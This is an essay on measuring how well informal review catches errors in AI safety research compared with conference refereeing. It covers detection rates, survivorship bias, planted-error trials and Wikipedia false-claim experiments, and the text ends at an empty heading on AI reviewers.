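# Do Informal Reviews Catch Errors in AI Safety Research? How to Measure It and What the Evidence Shows

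## How AI safety research gets reviewed and what counts as catching an error

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. The work includes proofs, experiments on language models, forecasts and much plain argument, and some of it is wrong. In most sciences, the standard check is refereeing, in which a journal or conference appoints people to read a manuscript and advise on whether to accept it. Much AI safety work is never refereed, or is refereed only after most of its audience has read it. Instead it gets informal review, which is critical checking outside any venue's accept-or-reject process. This includes comments under a post, reviews that a funder or company commissions, prize contests and public debates. Nobody appears to have directly measured how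 many mistakes these catch compared with referees, by putting the same safety papers through several kinds of review and counting the errors each one found.

### Why so much of the work skips the journals

One reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which feels more like three years at the frontier of AI. Researchers across machine learning now post papers on arXiv, a server that hosts manuscripts before peer review, and most people have seen the big ones on Twitter by the time of the conference. Another reason is that the strongest models are closed to outsiders, so many people who want to study them join the companies that build them, and those companies publish on their own sites.

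David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tend to give him other, more mundane reasons: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy.

Some of the field's founders also thought they could do better than journals. In 2018, the team behind LessWrong, a public web forum where many alignment researchers post, launched a more selective offshoot called the AI Alignment Forum. In the new forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team argues that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" (its description of peer review) are the most promising route to good standards.

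A good part of this output comes with a warning attached. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's interpretability team asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* carries the subtitle "Informal updates from the OpenAI team". Such labels complicate any count of errors, since a slip in a preliminary note is a different thing from the same slip in a finished paper. Company work does get read before release, though not always for correctness. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers there, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned optics. (That is one anonymous account of one company.)

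### Who reads, and on what terms

Safety papers that go to referees mostly go to the big machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR (2026) gathered 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each. The reviewers are unpaid, have several weeks, and are either volunteers or authors whom the conference requires to review in return. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, which calls for a conference track for refutations, could find only two incentives to review well. The best reviewers get free registration, and negligent ones risk the rejection of their own submissions, though conferences rarely carry out this threat. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the chairs concede that growth makes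 the process noisier.

On the NeurIPS (2026) review form, referees score a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give an overall score from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Only referees who choose a confidence of 5 affirm that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and those who choose 1 to 3 state that they did not. Referees don't have to open the supplementary material, where authors put code and data. For theory papers, NeurIPS (2026) expects referees to examine the core arguments enough to be highly confident in the results, but not to verify every line.

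Authors may answer the reviews but may not submit a revised paper during the discussion. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the exchange and recommends a decision. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors choose to release them, so an error that gets a paper rejected may never become public. Review ends at acceptance, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper, no way to attach an erratum, and no power to compel a retraction.

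Public comments work in nearly the opposite way. Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment at any time after a post appears, and nobody assigns the reading, specifies what to comment on or pays for it. The Alignment Forum is more restrictive. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could post and comment directly, and a professional job in alignment was not enough to join. Non-members' contributions wait up to three days for a decision there but appear on LessWrong immediately, according to the AI Alignment Forum. Critics also write on blogs, social media and ICLR's public submission pages. The author may fix the work, argue or say nothing. *You can just review things* (Patel and Chan, 2026) observes that informal reviewers in general have no authority over acceptance.

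In a commissioned review, someone who needs an answer chooses the reviewers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mathematical safety research. MIRI nominated five results, which were assessed by four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) lists the questions. Outside reviewers had to say what was new in a paper, how long a graduate student would need to match it, and how significant and clear it was. Only one question was about soundness: whether the paper proceeded "in a logically defensible way based on reasonable premises". The answers informed a day-long meeting and then a decision to give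 $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI's director replied publicly to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

Commissioned reviewers can also see material that other outsiders cannot. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR read an unredacted version, then a revised one, and published a review of each with an appendix on the differences. For a second Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists among its evidence a draft internal review and the answers to more than two dozen questions. In these cases, the authors receive the findings while they can still change the text. METR expected the public report to incorporate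 the changes it had anticipated in its updated review.

In a contest, reviewers select themselves. A sponsor announces a question, a prize and a deadline, people enter if they like their chances of winning, and judges read the entries and pay the winners. A bounty instead pays for each flaw that the sponsor confirms. Both usually start after the target work is public. Unlike comments, both require someone to judge the criticisms, but the judge is often the sponsor whose work or opinion is being criticized, and losing entries may get no public response.

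In a public debate, researchers who disagree argue in front of an audience, in writing or on a stage. (This is different from the AI safety technique called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.) Participants are usually unpaid. They defend a position and typically challenge a whole worldview rather than a manuscript. Sometimes one of them concedes a point, but more often the debate produces only a transcript, and each reader decides privately who was wrong.

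### Kinds of error

The examples below for code, statistics and leakage are invented. The others are real disputes, and all but the last come from Schaeffer and colleagues.

- Proof: OpenAI researchers gave an exact formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, for how far a model's outputs shift when one samples *n* answers and keeps the best. The formula is only an upper bound.
- Code: a scoring script counts blank answers as safe refusals.
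- Statistics: an author treats a thousand answers to the same ten prompts as a thousand independent observations, and reports a margin of error that is much too small.
- Data or evaluation leakage: the test questions were in the training data, so a test of reasoning measures memory.
- A claim stronger than its evidence: several papers forecast that generative models will rapidly degrade as they train on other models' output, on the strength of experiments that threw away all the original human data.
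- Omission: a prize-winning optimization paper presented as new a method whose core, according to a critic, was eight years old.
- Faulty conceptual argument: MIRI treated certain obstacles in formal logic as a guide to the problems of advanced AI, and reviewers doubted that future systems would reason in a way that meets those obstacles.

It is unclear whether the MIRI example is an error. The paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, described software that lets a formal logic reason about proofs in a copy of itself. The motivation was that an AI designing its own successor would have to trust reasoning much like its own, which Gödel's incompleteness theorems make difficult. The outside reviewer called the work an important milestone, while both advisers doubted that the obstacle would matter for practical AI systems. Yet one adviser wrote, in the reviews that Open Philanthropy published,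 that there was "room for legitimate disagreement" and that anyone who finds the case clear-cut has probably not engaged with it seriously.

To score that objection, an independent judge would have to forecast what future AI systems will look like, because there is no algebra to check. The ruling would also depend on who was judging. Open Philanthropy noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more back-and-forth, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But the prediction was also convenient for MIRI, and the reviews alone can't show whether it was correct.

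### From noticing to correcting

People say that a review "caught" an error when any of five things has happened: someone noticed it, someone reported it where others could see it, someone competent and independent confirmed it, the authors or a venue corrected the work, or readers who had relied on the work learned of the correction. Each can happen without the next.

Take a 2024 paper that proposed a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. A researcher noticed that the authors had badly tuned the standard method they were comparing against, and reported this on Twitter. There it stayed. The researcher said publicly that the field would not value a publication on the point, and never wrote one. In the case of the best-of-*n* formula, later mathematical work confirmed the mistake, but as far as Schaeffer and colleagues know nobody has gone back to see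 whether the studies built on the formula change. Agreement from an official is no guarantee either. Schaeffer commented publicly that an ICLR 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence, and the area chair rejected the paper. The conference then overruled the area chair and gave the paper a spotlight. (This is Schaeffer's own telling, and Schaeffer is a party to the dispute.)

Whether a critique reaches readers is the hardest part to observe. One well-known paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. A published critique of that paper has about 2% as many citations as the original. Citations are a poor measure of who has read a paper, but the gap is large.

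### Recall, precision and the rest

Recall is the share of existing errors that a review finds. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. An error is material if fixing it changes a conclusion, a headline number, or a decision based on the work.

Suppose a manuscript contains ten errors, four of them material. A reviewer reports eight errors, of which five are real, and one of those five is material. Recall is 5/10, or 50%, and precision is 5/8, or about 63%. Recall for material errors is only 1/4, or 25%. Someone about to act on the paper needs this last figure, because a reviewer who catches many typos but no material errors can still have high overall recall.

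In 2026, ICLR used an automated tool to find invented references by checking each submission's references against bibliographic databases and the web. The tool raised many false alarms, for instance where authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked what it flagged, the program chairs checked again, and at least three people looked at every flagged paper before ICLR rejected any for invented references. These checks did a lot for precision but nothing for recall, because nobody rechecked the references that the tool had passed. NeurIPS is running a trial in 2026 of reviewing with and without a language model's help, in which area chairs rate the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them. These ratings measure neither precision nor recall, since an area chair may think highly of a review that missed a fatal error.

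Whether an error is material depends on whose decision is at stake. The best-of-*n* formula is certainly wrong, but nobody can say whether the error is material until somebody reruns the later studies.

Delay is the time from a work's release to one of the five events, and it can vary greatly depending on which event is chosen. "Doc2Vec", a 2014 paper on representing documents as vectors, has nearly 14,000 citations. In 2015 its second author said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but the story remained scattered across internet comments until two researchers pieced it together in 2023. The delay was one year to a report and nine years to a usable account.

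Cost per material error is the money or hours spent on a review divided by the number of material errors it finds. Prices for reviews are scarce and usually cover other work too. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for forecasters with strong track records to review a report by its analyst Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, but the contract also paid for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Unpaid reviews still take time. If each ICLR review took three hours, which is a guess, reviewing for the 2026 conference took about 228,000 hours.

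Dividing those hours by the number of errors found would be unfair to referees, though, because they also select and rank papers. ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, which gives a reader with little time a shorter list even if referees found no mistakes. The top overall score at NeurIPS requires "groundbreaking impact" as well as technical flawlessness, so a paper can be entirely correct and still not receive it. Referees spent some of the 228,000 hours deciding which correct papers were interesting, but no conference records how many.

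## Why a list of corrections does not give a detection rate

Neither conferences nor LessWrong count the errors that their referees and commenters find. Public corrections, such as retractions, published errata, and posts whose authors thank a commenter and fix a mistake, are an unreliable substitute for that count. An error has to get through several steps before it appears on a list of corrections, and the share of errors lost at each step differs between review mechanisms. The differences are sometimes large enough that the mechanism with the longest list is not the best at detecting errors.

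### From an error to a correction

For any one mechanism:

*recorded corrections = errors present × share read closely × share noticed × share reported × share publicly recorded*

Each share is a share of the errors left after the previous step, so "share noticed" covers only errors that someone read closely enough to have a chance of noticing. "Publicly recorded" means that an outsider could later find a correction notice, a retraction or an acknowledged edit. An outsider usually knows only the number on the left. Six recorded corrections could come from 200 errors if 3% of them reached the record, or from 12 errors if half did.

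In an invented example, two sets of 100 papers contain 200 errors per set. One set gets only public comments and the other gets only refereeing.

| | Comments | Refereeing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 200 | 200 |
| Read closely | 40 (20%) | 200 (100%) |
| Noticed | 20 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Reported | 12 (60%) | 54 (90%) |
| Publicly recorded | 6 (50%) | about 3 (5%) |

In this example, referees noticed three times as many errors as commenters, but the public record contains twice as many errors caught by commenters as by referees. Referees reported nearly all of their errors confidentially, and then the authors quietly fixed the paper or the venue rejected it. The 5% of referees' finds that became public is a made-up figure, but a low one is realistic where a conference keeps its reviews of rejected papers private, as NeurIPS does by default.

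In this invented example, commenters notice half of the errors in what they read closely, compared with 30% for referees. They still catch a smaller share of all errors, because four-fifths of the errors are in papers that no commenter reads closely. Someone trying to improve the comments should therefore recruit more readers instead of better ones, but could learn this only by measuring each step separately.

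Nobody appears to have measured these shares for AI safety papers. Researchers in other fields have measured a few of them, and the last one can take almost any value. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the outcomes researchers had promised to measure with those they reported in every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction, and the team sent the journal a standardized letter about each of those trials. The *British Medical Journal* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all the letters they received, at least online. *The Lancet* published 80%, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The same people looked for the same kind of error and reported it in the same format, yet the share recorded ranged from 0% to 100% depending on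 the journal. Someone counting published letters would find two misreported trials at the *British Medical Journal* and none at the *New England Journal*, which had received 20 letters.

PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, provides broader evidence on the same step. *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, by Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, covers 17,244 articles with PubPeer comments. Journals had issued editorial notices for only 21.5% of the articles whose reported problems deserved one. That figure probably understates how often journals act on real errors, because some complaints may be unfounded, as the authors accept according to Pesquisa FAPESP, and journals don't announce the investigations they drop.

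Many errors are never reported, even by authors, who know more than anyone about how their work could be wrong. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 scientists and found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. Only 17% of those cases were on public record. Among respondents who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings. The survey recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

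### The unknown number of errors

A detection rate is the number of errors found divided by the number present, and a list of corrections doesn't include the second number. Finding it usually requires checking everything. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) describes a team that did this for one kind of mistake. Cancer papers often state that a particular DNA sequence targets a particular human gene, and when the statement is false, so are the results that depend on it. Using software they had built, the team checked two oncology journals from cover to cover, covering 13,700 sequences in 3,400 papers, and found errors in 21% of the papers. Other work had cited those 712 papers about 17,000 times. Papers were retracted slowly or not at all, so the journals' retractions would have revealed little of the problem.

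Few mistakes in AI safety research can be found by looking something up. For example, no database shows whether an experiment on a small model supports a conclusion about future models. To measure a detection rate without such a database, researchers can plant errors themselves, so that they know how many there are, or estimate the total from the overlap between the errors that independent reviewers find (capture–recapture).

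Without a total, even a clear trend is hard to interpret. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, found that the frequency of retractions had grown by about 20% a year since 1980. One could take that as a sign of worsening science. But errata had not become more frequent, as they should have if scientists were getting sloppier. The share of journals that retracted anything had also risen steeply, while the number of retractions per retracting journal had barely moved. Fanelli concluded that journals had become readier to retract. (The analysis did not look at what the errata corrected, so the errors could have become more serious without becoming more common.)

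*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyzed 46,087 retractions and found that totals range from 354 to over 11,000 per publisher. It argues that a publisher's total depends on its willingness and capacity to act as well as on how much misconduct there is in its papers. Fanelli advises suspicion of journals and fields that rarely retract. By that standard, a short list of corrections at a machine learning conference is not reassuring, since the largest conferences generally can't force a retraction.

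### Survivorship

Survivorship is the distortion that arises when people can count only the errors that someone found, reported and recorded. For example, *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), a blog post, examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. The blogger expected 10% to 20% of them to have had a PubPeer comment before the retraction, but 58% did.

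That result is impressive, and it is evidence against the idea that online critics are cranks. But it measures the share of retracted papers that had earlier comments, while recall is the share of all flawed papers that had comments. The 800 papers don't include flawed papers that nobody noticed or papers that commenters flagged but journals took no action on.

Suppose that commenters flagged 1,000 highly cited papers that deserved retraction. Journals retracted 464 of these and another 336 that nobody had flagged, so commenters had flagged 58% of the 800 retracted papers. That percentage would be the same whether 2,000 or 10,000 highly cited papers deserved retraction, but commenters would have found half of them in the first case and a tenth in the second.

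The errors that get corrected are also an unrepresentative sample, because a duplicated image or an impossible number is easier to demonstrate to an editor than a weak argument. The objection about whether MIRI's obstacles in logic would matter to real AI systems, for example, may never produce a correction even if it is right. A list of corrections will therefore contain too many provable errors, and it will make a mechanism that is good at conceptual criticism look worse than it is.

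### Different papers and the missing counterfactual

Commenters choose papers that interest them, often because the work is famous, surprising or annoying, while referees review whatever is submitted. If commenters find more errors per paper than referees do, they may be better at finding errors, or they may have chosen papers with more errors. To tell which, one would need to know what would have happened to the same papers under a different review or none.

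The closest anyone has come to ranking review procedures by their corrections is probably Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications*. They asked journal editors how their journals had reviewed papers since 2000, got 361 useful answers, and matched these to 833,172 articles, of which 670 had ended in retraction. Journals that involve the wider community in review had published 17.6% of the articles but only 5.1% of the retracted ones. Journals that review after publication had published about 7,000 articles and retracted none, where the average rate would give five or six. (The authors did not find the second difference statistically significant.)

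This may be good news for informal review, since many readers together may stop bad papers early, or it may mean that these journals deal with problems in the comments and seldom issue a formal retraction. Horbach and Halffman compare the difficulty to that of crime statistics, where the number of recorded crimes depends on the police as well as on the criminals. For community review, they think better detection is the likelier explanation, because they doubt that such journals would be lax about correcting errors. In the social sciences and humanities, journals that let reviewers see authors' names account for 19% of articles and 87% of retractions, and here they suggest that the high rate might reflect more willingness to act on errors. Both guesses are sensible, but nobody could tell from the retraction counts whether either is right. Horbach and Halffman suggest randomized trials to find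 out whether revealing reviewers' identities helps, a question their data could not settle.

We also don't know whether an individual error would have been caught without the informal review. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress looks at PubPeer comments on articles in three journals. The editors had not known about the comments, but they had already issued three corrections and two expressions of concern about the articles. Anyone who saw only a comment and a correction on the same paper would credit the commenter. An unknown share of the 58% may be cases like this.

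### Order

Reviews also happen in sequence, so later reviewers can find only the errors that earlier ones left. Commenters on a published conference paper see the errors that its referees missed. AI safety work is often public before any referee sees it, so its referees may instead see only the errors that commenters left.

So we need to distinguish a check's total catch, which is all the errors it would find alone, from its marginal catch, which is the errors it finds that the other checks in use would have missed. Total catch matters to someone who can run only one check, but someone deciding whether to add a check to an existing process should look at its marginal catch.

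Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the mathematics for software. Let *a*(*i*) be the probability that check A misses error *i*, and let E stand for the average over all errors. One round of A misses a share E[*a*] of the errors. If a second, independent round follows, the share that both miss is

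E[*a*²] = (E[*a*])² + Var(*a*).

The variance is zero only if all errors are equally hard to find. Otherwise the second round finds a smaller share of what remains than the first round found of the whole, because the errors that remain are disproportionately the hard ones. For two different checks, A and B, the share that both miss is

E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

If the errors that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two together catch more errors than they would if their misses were unrelated.

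They illustrated this with an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight known faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Some read the code and others ran tests. On the second program, the average code reader missed 44.0% of the faults and the average tester missed 49.3%. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From the miss rates for individual faults, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, while one round of reading and one of testing would leave 17.9%. Adding a tester to a code reader would therefore find more faults than adding a second reader, even though testing was the weaker method on its own.

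The credit each method gets depends on who goes first. If the reader does, the reader finds 56.0% of the faults and the tester adds another 26.1%. If the tester goes first, the tester finds 50.7% and the reader adds 31.4%. The combined catch is 82.1% in both cases, but whichever method comes second looks much worse than it is. A tally of errors found by commenters after refereeing, set beside a tally of errors found by referees, has the same flaw. (The calculation also assumes that the checkers work independently. Commenters read one another's comments, so a second commenter may add even less than the formula implies.)

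### What silence is worth

Most papers and posts never receive serious public criticism. It is natural to think that if one had a big mistake, somebody would have pointed it out. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg discusses this kind of inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists his five conditions for relying on it: there is a source that would cover the matter, its coverage is reliable, enough time has passed, the source has not reported it, and you are in a position to hear from the source.

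Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, argues that laypeople who trust experts may dismiss an objection on the grounds that experts would have dealt with it by now if it were any good, provided that a change in expert opinion would have reached them. Levy thinks this works for the broad outlines of claims that matter to public policy, but not for fine details or esoteric subjects. A layperson can't dismiss a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini this way, because the news might never have reached them. Most AI safety papers are more like the Santorini date than the broad outlines of climate science, because few people are able to check a given proof or scoring script, and fewer would announce the result.

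Bayes' rule, which gives the way to revise a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on this. Let *p* be the probability that a paper contains a material error before you know how anyone has responded to it, and let *d* be the probability that, if it does, somebody would have detected the error and reported it where you would see. Assume for now that nobody makes such a criticism of a sound paper. Then

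P(error | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose that 40 out of 100 papers contain a material error. If the detection rate *d* is 10%, critics expose four of the 40, leaving 36 flawed papers among the 96 that nobody has criticized. An uncriticized paper then has a 37.5% chance of being flawed, only slightly below the original 40%. If *d* is 70%, critics expose 28, leaving 12 flawed papers among 72, and the chance falls to about 17%.

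The value of silence as evidence depends almost entirely on *d*, the product of the shares read, noticed and reported. In the invented example, *d* for comments was 20% × 50% × 60%, or 6%, so silence would lower a 40% risk only to about 38.5%. Learning that one of those commenters had read the paper closely would raise *d* to 30% and lower the risk to about 32%. If that reader also said honestly that they had found nothing wrong, this would rule out unreported finds and lower the risk to 25%. A short comment such as "I checked the whole thing and it seems fine" can therefore be much stronger evidence than months without complaints, although people rarely write one.

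False alarms make silence weaker evidence that a paper is sound. If critics object to 20% of sound papers and *d* is 70%, silence lowers the risk of a flaw to 20% instead of 17%. If they object to sound and flawed papers equally often, silence does not change the risk.

Corrections also take time. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, found that 2,047 retracted articles were retracted an average of 33 months after publication. The first criticism presumably came sooner in many cases, but a lack of criticism of a post from last month is still very weak evidence that the post is correct. The average was 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones, which suggests that journals have sped up. Part of the drop, though, is probably because the slowest retractions of the newer articles had not happened yet, and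 Steen and colleagues warn that some recent flawed articles may not have been recognized so far.

### Famous catches

A defender of informal review might object that it must work, because outsiders have publicly refuted prominent papers that referees had accepted and even honored.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper on protecting privacy in machine learning that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a major conference, in 2022. Critics responded that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to prove. In another case, a *Nature* paper and two highlighted NeurIPS papers claimed that patterns like those in mammalian brains emerge naturally in artificial networks trained to keep track of their own position. Critics including Schaeffer showed that the researchers had subtly built the patterns in.

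These examples show that outside critics can catch serious errors after referees have missed them, so the marginal catch of informal review is above zero, but they don't show how far above. Suppose that 300 prominent papers contain a material error. Critics would produce six famous catches if they exposed 2% of these papers, and 150 if they exposed half. An essay in praise of informal review would have room for about six examples in either case, so readers couldn't use it to tell which rate was correct.

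Memorable catches also tend to be the easy ones. Patel and Chan open their study with a 2024 biology paper containing an AI-generated picture of a rat with enormous genitals and misspelled labels, which anyone could see was wrong. Scientists mocked it online, and the journal issued an expression of concern the same day and soon retracted the paper. In their next example, an economist complained on Twitter that a paper about slavery and Jim Crow had neglected the data and findings of an earlier study. The published article has not been corrected. Patel and Chan picked their cases to develop a theory of informal review, so the proportion of successes among them can't be used to estimate the proportion elsewhere.

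Some well-known corrections also show that errors went uncorrected for years. In 2021 a group re-evaluated more than 16 high-profile publications on deep reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. Some of the papers were six years old by then. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the field had lost significant time and resources to an illusion of progress.

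The same caution applies to anyone who uses these cases against referees, whose own catches rarely become public.

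## Experiments with planted errors

In these experiments, the experimenter puts known mistakes into a manuscript and sends it to reviewers who don't know where they are. The experimenter therefore knows how many planted errors there are to find, whereas a list of corrections doesn't include the total number of errors. Every reviewer gets the same manuscript, so no one can do better by choosing a paper with easier mistakes. Randomly assigning reviewers to different procedures also lets the experimenter estimate what would have been caught under another procedure, which a list of corrections can't show.

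Precision is harder to measure with planted errors, because a reviewer's other complaints may concern real flaws in the original paper, and someone has to judge each complaint separately.

Trials that plant errors in manuscripts are rare. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, covers 22 trials, only two of which used manuscripts with added errors. The trials that measured how many planted errors human referees find come from medicine, so applying their results to AI safety research is an inference.

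### Medical referees

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Some reviewers could see who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. One group did not know it was in a study, in case people read more carefully when they think they are being observed. Just over half (221) returned a report, and on average they commented on two of the eight weaknesses. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, with no significant differences between groups.

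On a public forum, readers can usually see the author's name, and critics often sign their comments. If findings from medicine carry over, showing these names shouldn't much change how many errors people find, but it may change their verdict. In the medical research, reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although the confidence interval extended to no difference.

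Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyzed a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *British Medical Journal*. They randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught training package or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (a recall of 29%, 30% and 33%).

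Reviewers varied a lot in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing and peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. So some reviewers were better than others, and the number of errors a journal catches depends partly on which reviewers it asks.

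Reviewers most often spotted biased randomization, a major flaw in how the researchers had allocated patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend it. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall. This is partly because finding errors makes people recommend rejection, and some lenient reviewers may have noticed a flaw without thinking it worth writing down. Either way, a favorable review was poor evidence that the paper was sound, since most reviewers who wrote one had not mentioned the biased randomization.

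Training helped briefly. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the first report on the trial, found that the two trained groups caught an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the next paper they reviewed, against 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later the advantage had gone. The trained reviewers spent about two hours on a paper, hardly longer than the others, and even at their best they missed two-thirds of the major errors.

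These figures are for one reviewer, and ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If each reviewer finds 30% of the errors and all errors are equally hard to find, four independent reviewers would together catch 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But some errors are harder to find than others. If each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three of the nine errors and a 10% chance of finding each of the other six, average recall is still 30%, but four reviewers together catch only about 56%, because the additional reviewers mostly find the same easy errors again.

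The result a manuscript reports also affects how many errors reviewers find. Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals one of two versions of a manuscript, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. According to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version. They also rated the positive version's methods higher, though the methods sections were identical. This is a worry for AI safety, where many readers already have firm opinions about how dangerous AI is. Forum members who share a view might find fewer errors in posts that support it, but nobody appears to have tested that.

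The one relevant trial from computer science, *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024), showed some participants a flawed version of a paper and corrected it after they had submitted a first review. Its aim was to test whether reviewers cling to their initial scores, not to measure how many flaws they find.

### False claims in Wikipedia

No comparable trial seems to exist for comments on research. In the closest test of open commenting, people put false claims into Wikipedia, where anyone may correct an article and nobody has to read it.

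In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communications professor, made 13 false changes, ranging from obvious to subtle, to different Wikipedia articles. Halavais expected most of them to survive, but editors fixed all of them within hours, according to a blog post by CommerceNet. In another experiment that year, Frozen North inserted five errors over five days and reported in *Wikipedia != Authoritative?* that all of them remained until the experimenter removed them.

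Halavais had used a single account, so an editor who caught one false claim could look up the rest. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to make that harder by spreading out his changes. His data, which he posted online in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, cover 36 false claims in articles about philosophers. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 and marked three more as needing a citation. They left the other 18 alone, including a claim that Nietzsche considered burning unsold books for the insurance money.

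In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, Anderson (2008) reports a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes. Fourteen of the 15 removals came within eight hours, so a claim still there after eight hours had a good chance of lasting through the next day. Anderson also notes that editors caught 20–25% of the false claims by following a suspicious user's other changes. These catches made up around half of all removals, so counting each removal as an independent discovery would exaggerate how closely people were reading.

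Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the experiment and got "surprisingly similar results". Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, describes a longer experiment in which Gregory Kohs planted misinformation in 30 articles, and 63% of it lasted for weeks or months. Three of the false claims together had over 125,000 views. When Kohs began removing the false claims, an administrator blocked the account, and another editor began restoring them, reasoning that a blocked user's edits must be undone.

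A planted claim appears on the list of new edits that Wikipedia's editors watch, but many natural errors do not. For example, when a journal retracts a paper, an article that already cites it becomes unreliable without being edited. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), Haohan Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted papers, just over half of which predated the retraction. Corrections to these older citations took a median of 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

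Part of the gap between two hours and nearly four years comes from Magnus stopping the clock after two days. But most of it probably reflects where editors look. (A study of discovered hoaxes, *Disinformation on the Web*, can't settle the matter because of survivorship. It covers more than 20,000 Wikipedia hoaxes, of which 1% lasted over a year.)

Wikipedia is also easier to correct than a research forum. An editor who doubts that Boethius lost two fingers as a child can delete the sentence because it has no source, without the author's agreement. Someone who doubts a safety paper may have to rerun an experiment and then persuade the author. These tests show that volunteers can catch errors very quickly when the errors are new and easy to check, but are much weaker evidence about whether volunteers find a bad statistical assumption deep in a paper.

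### AI reviewers

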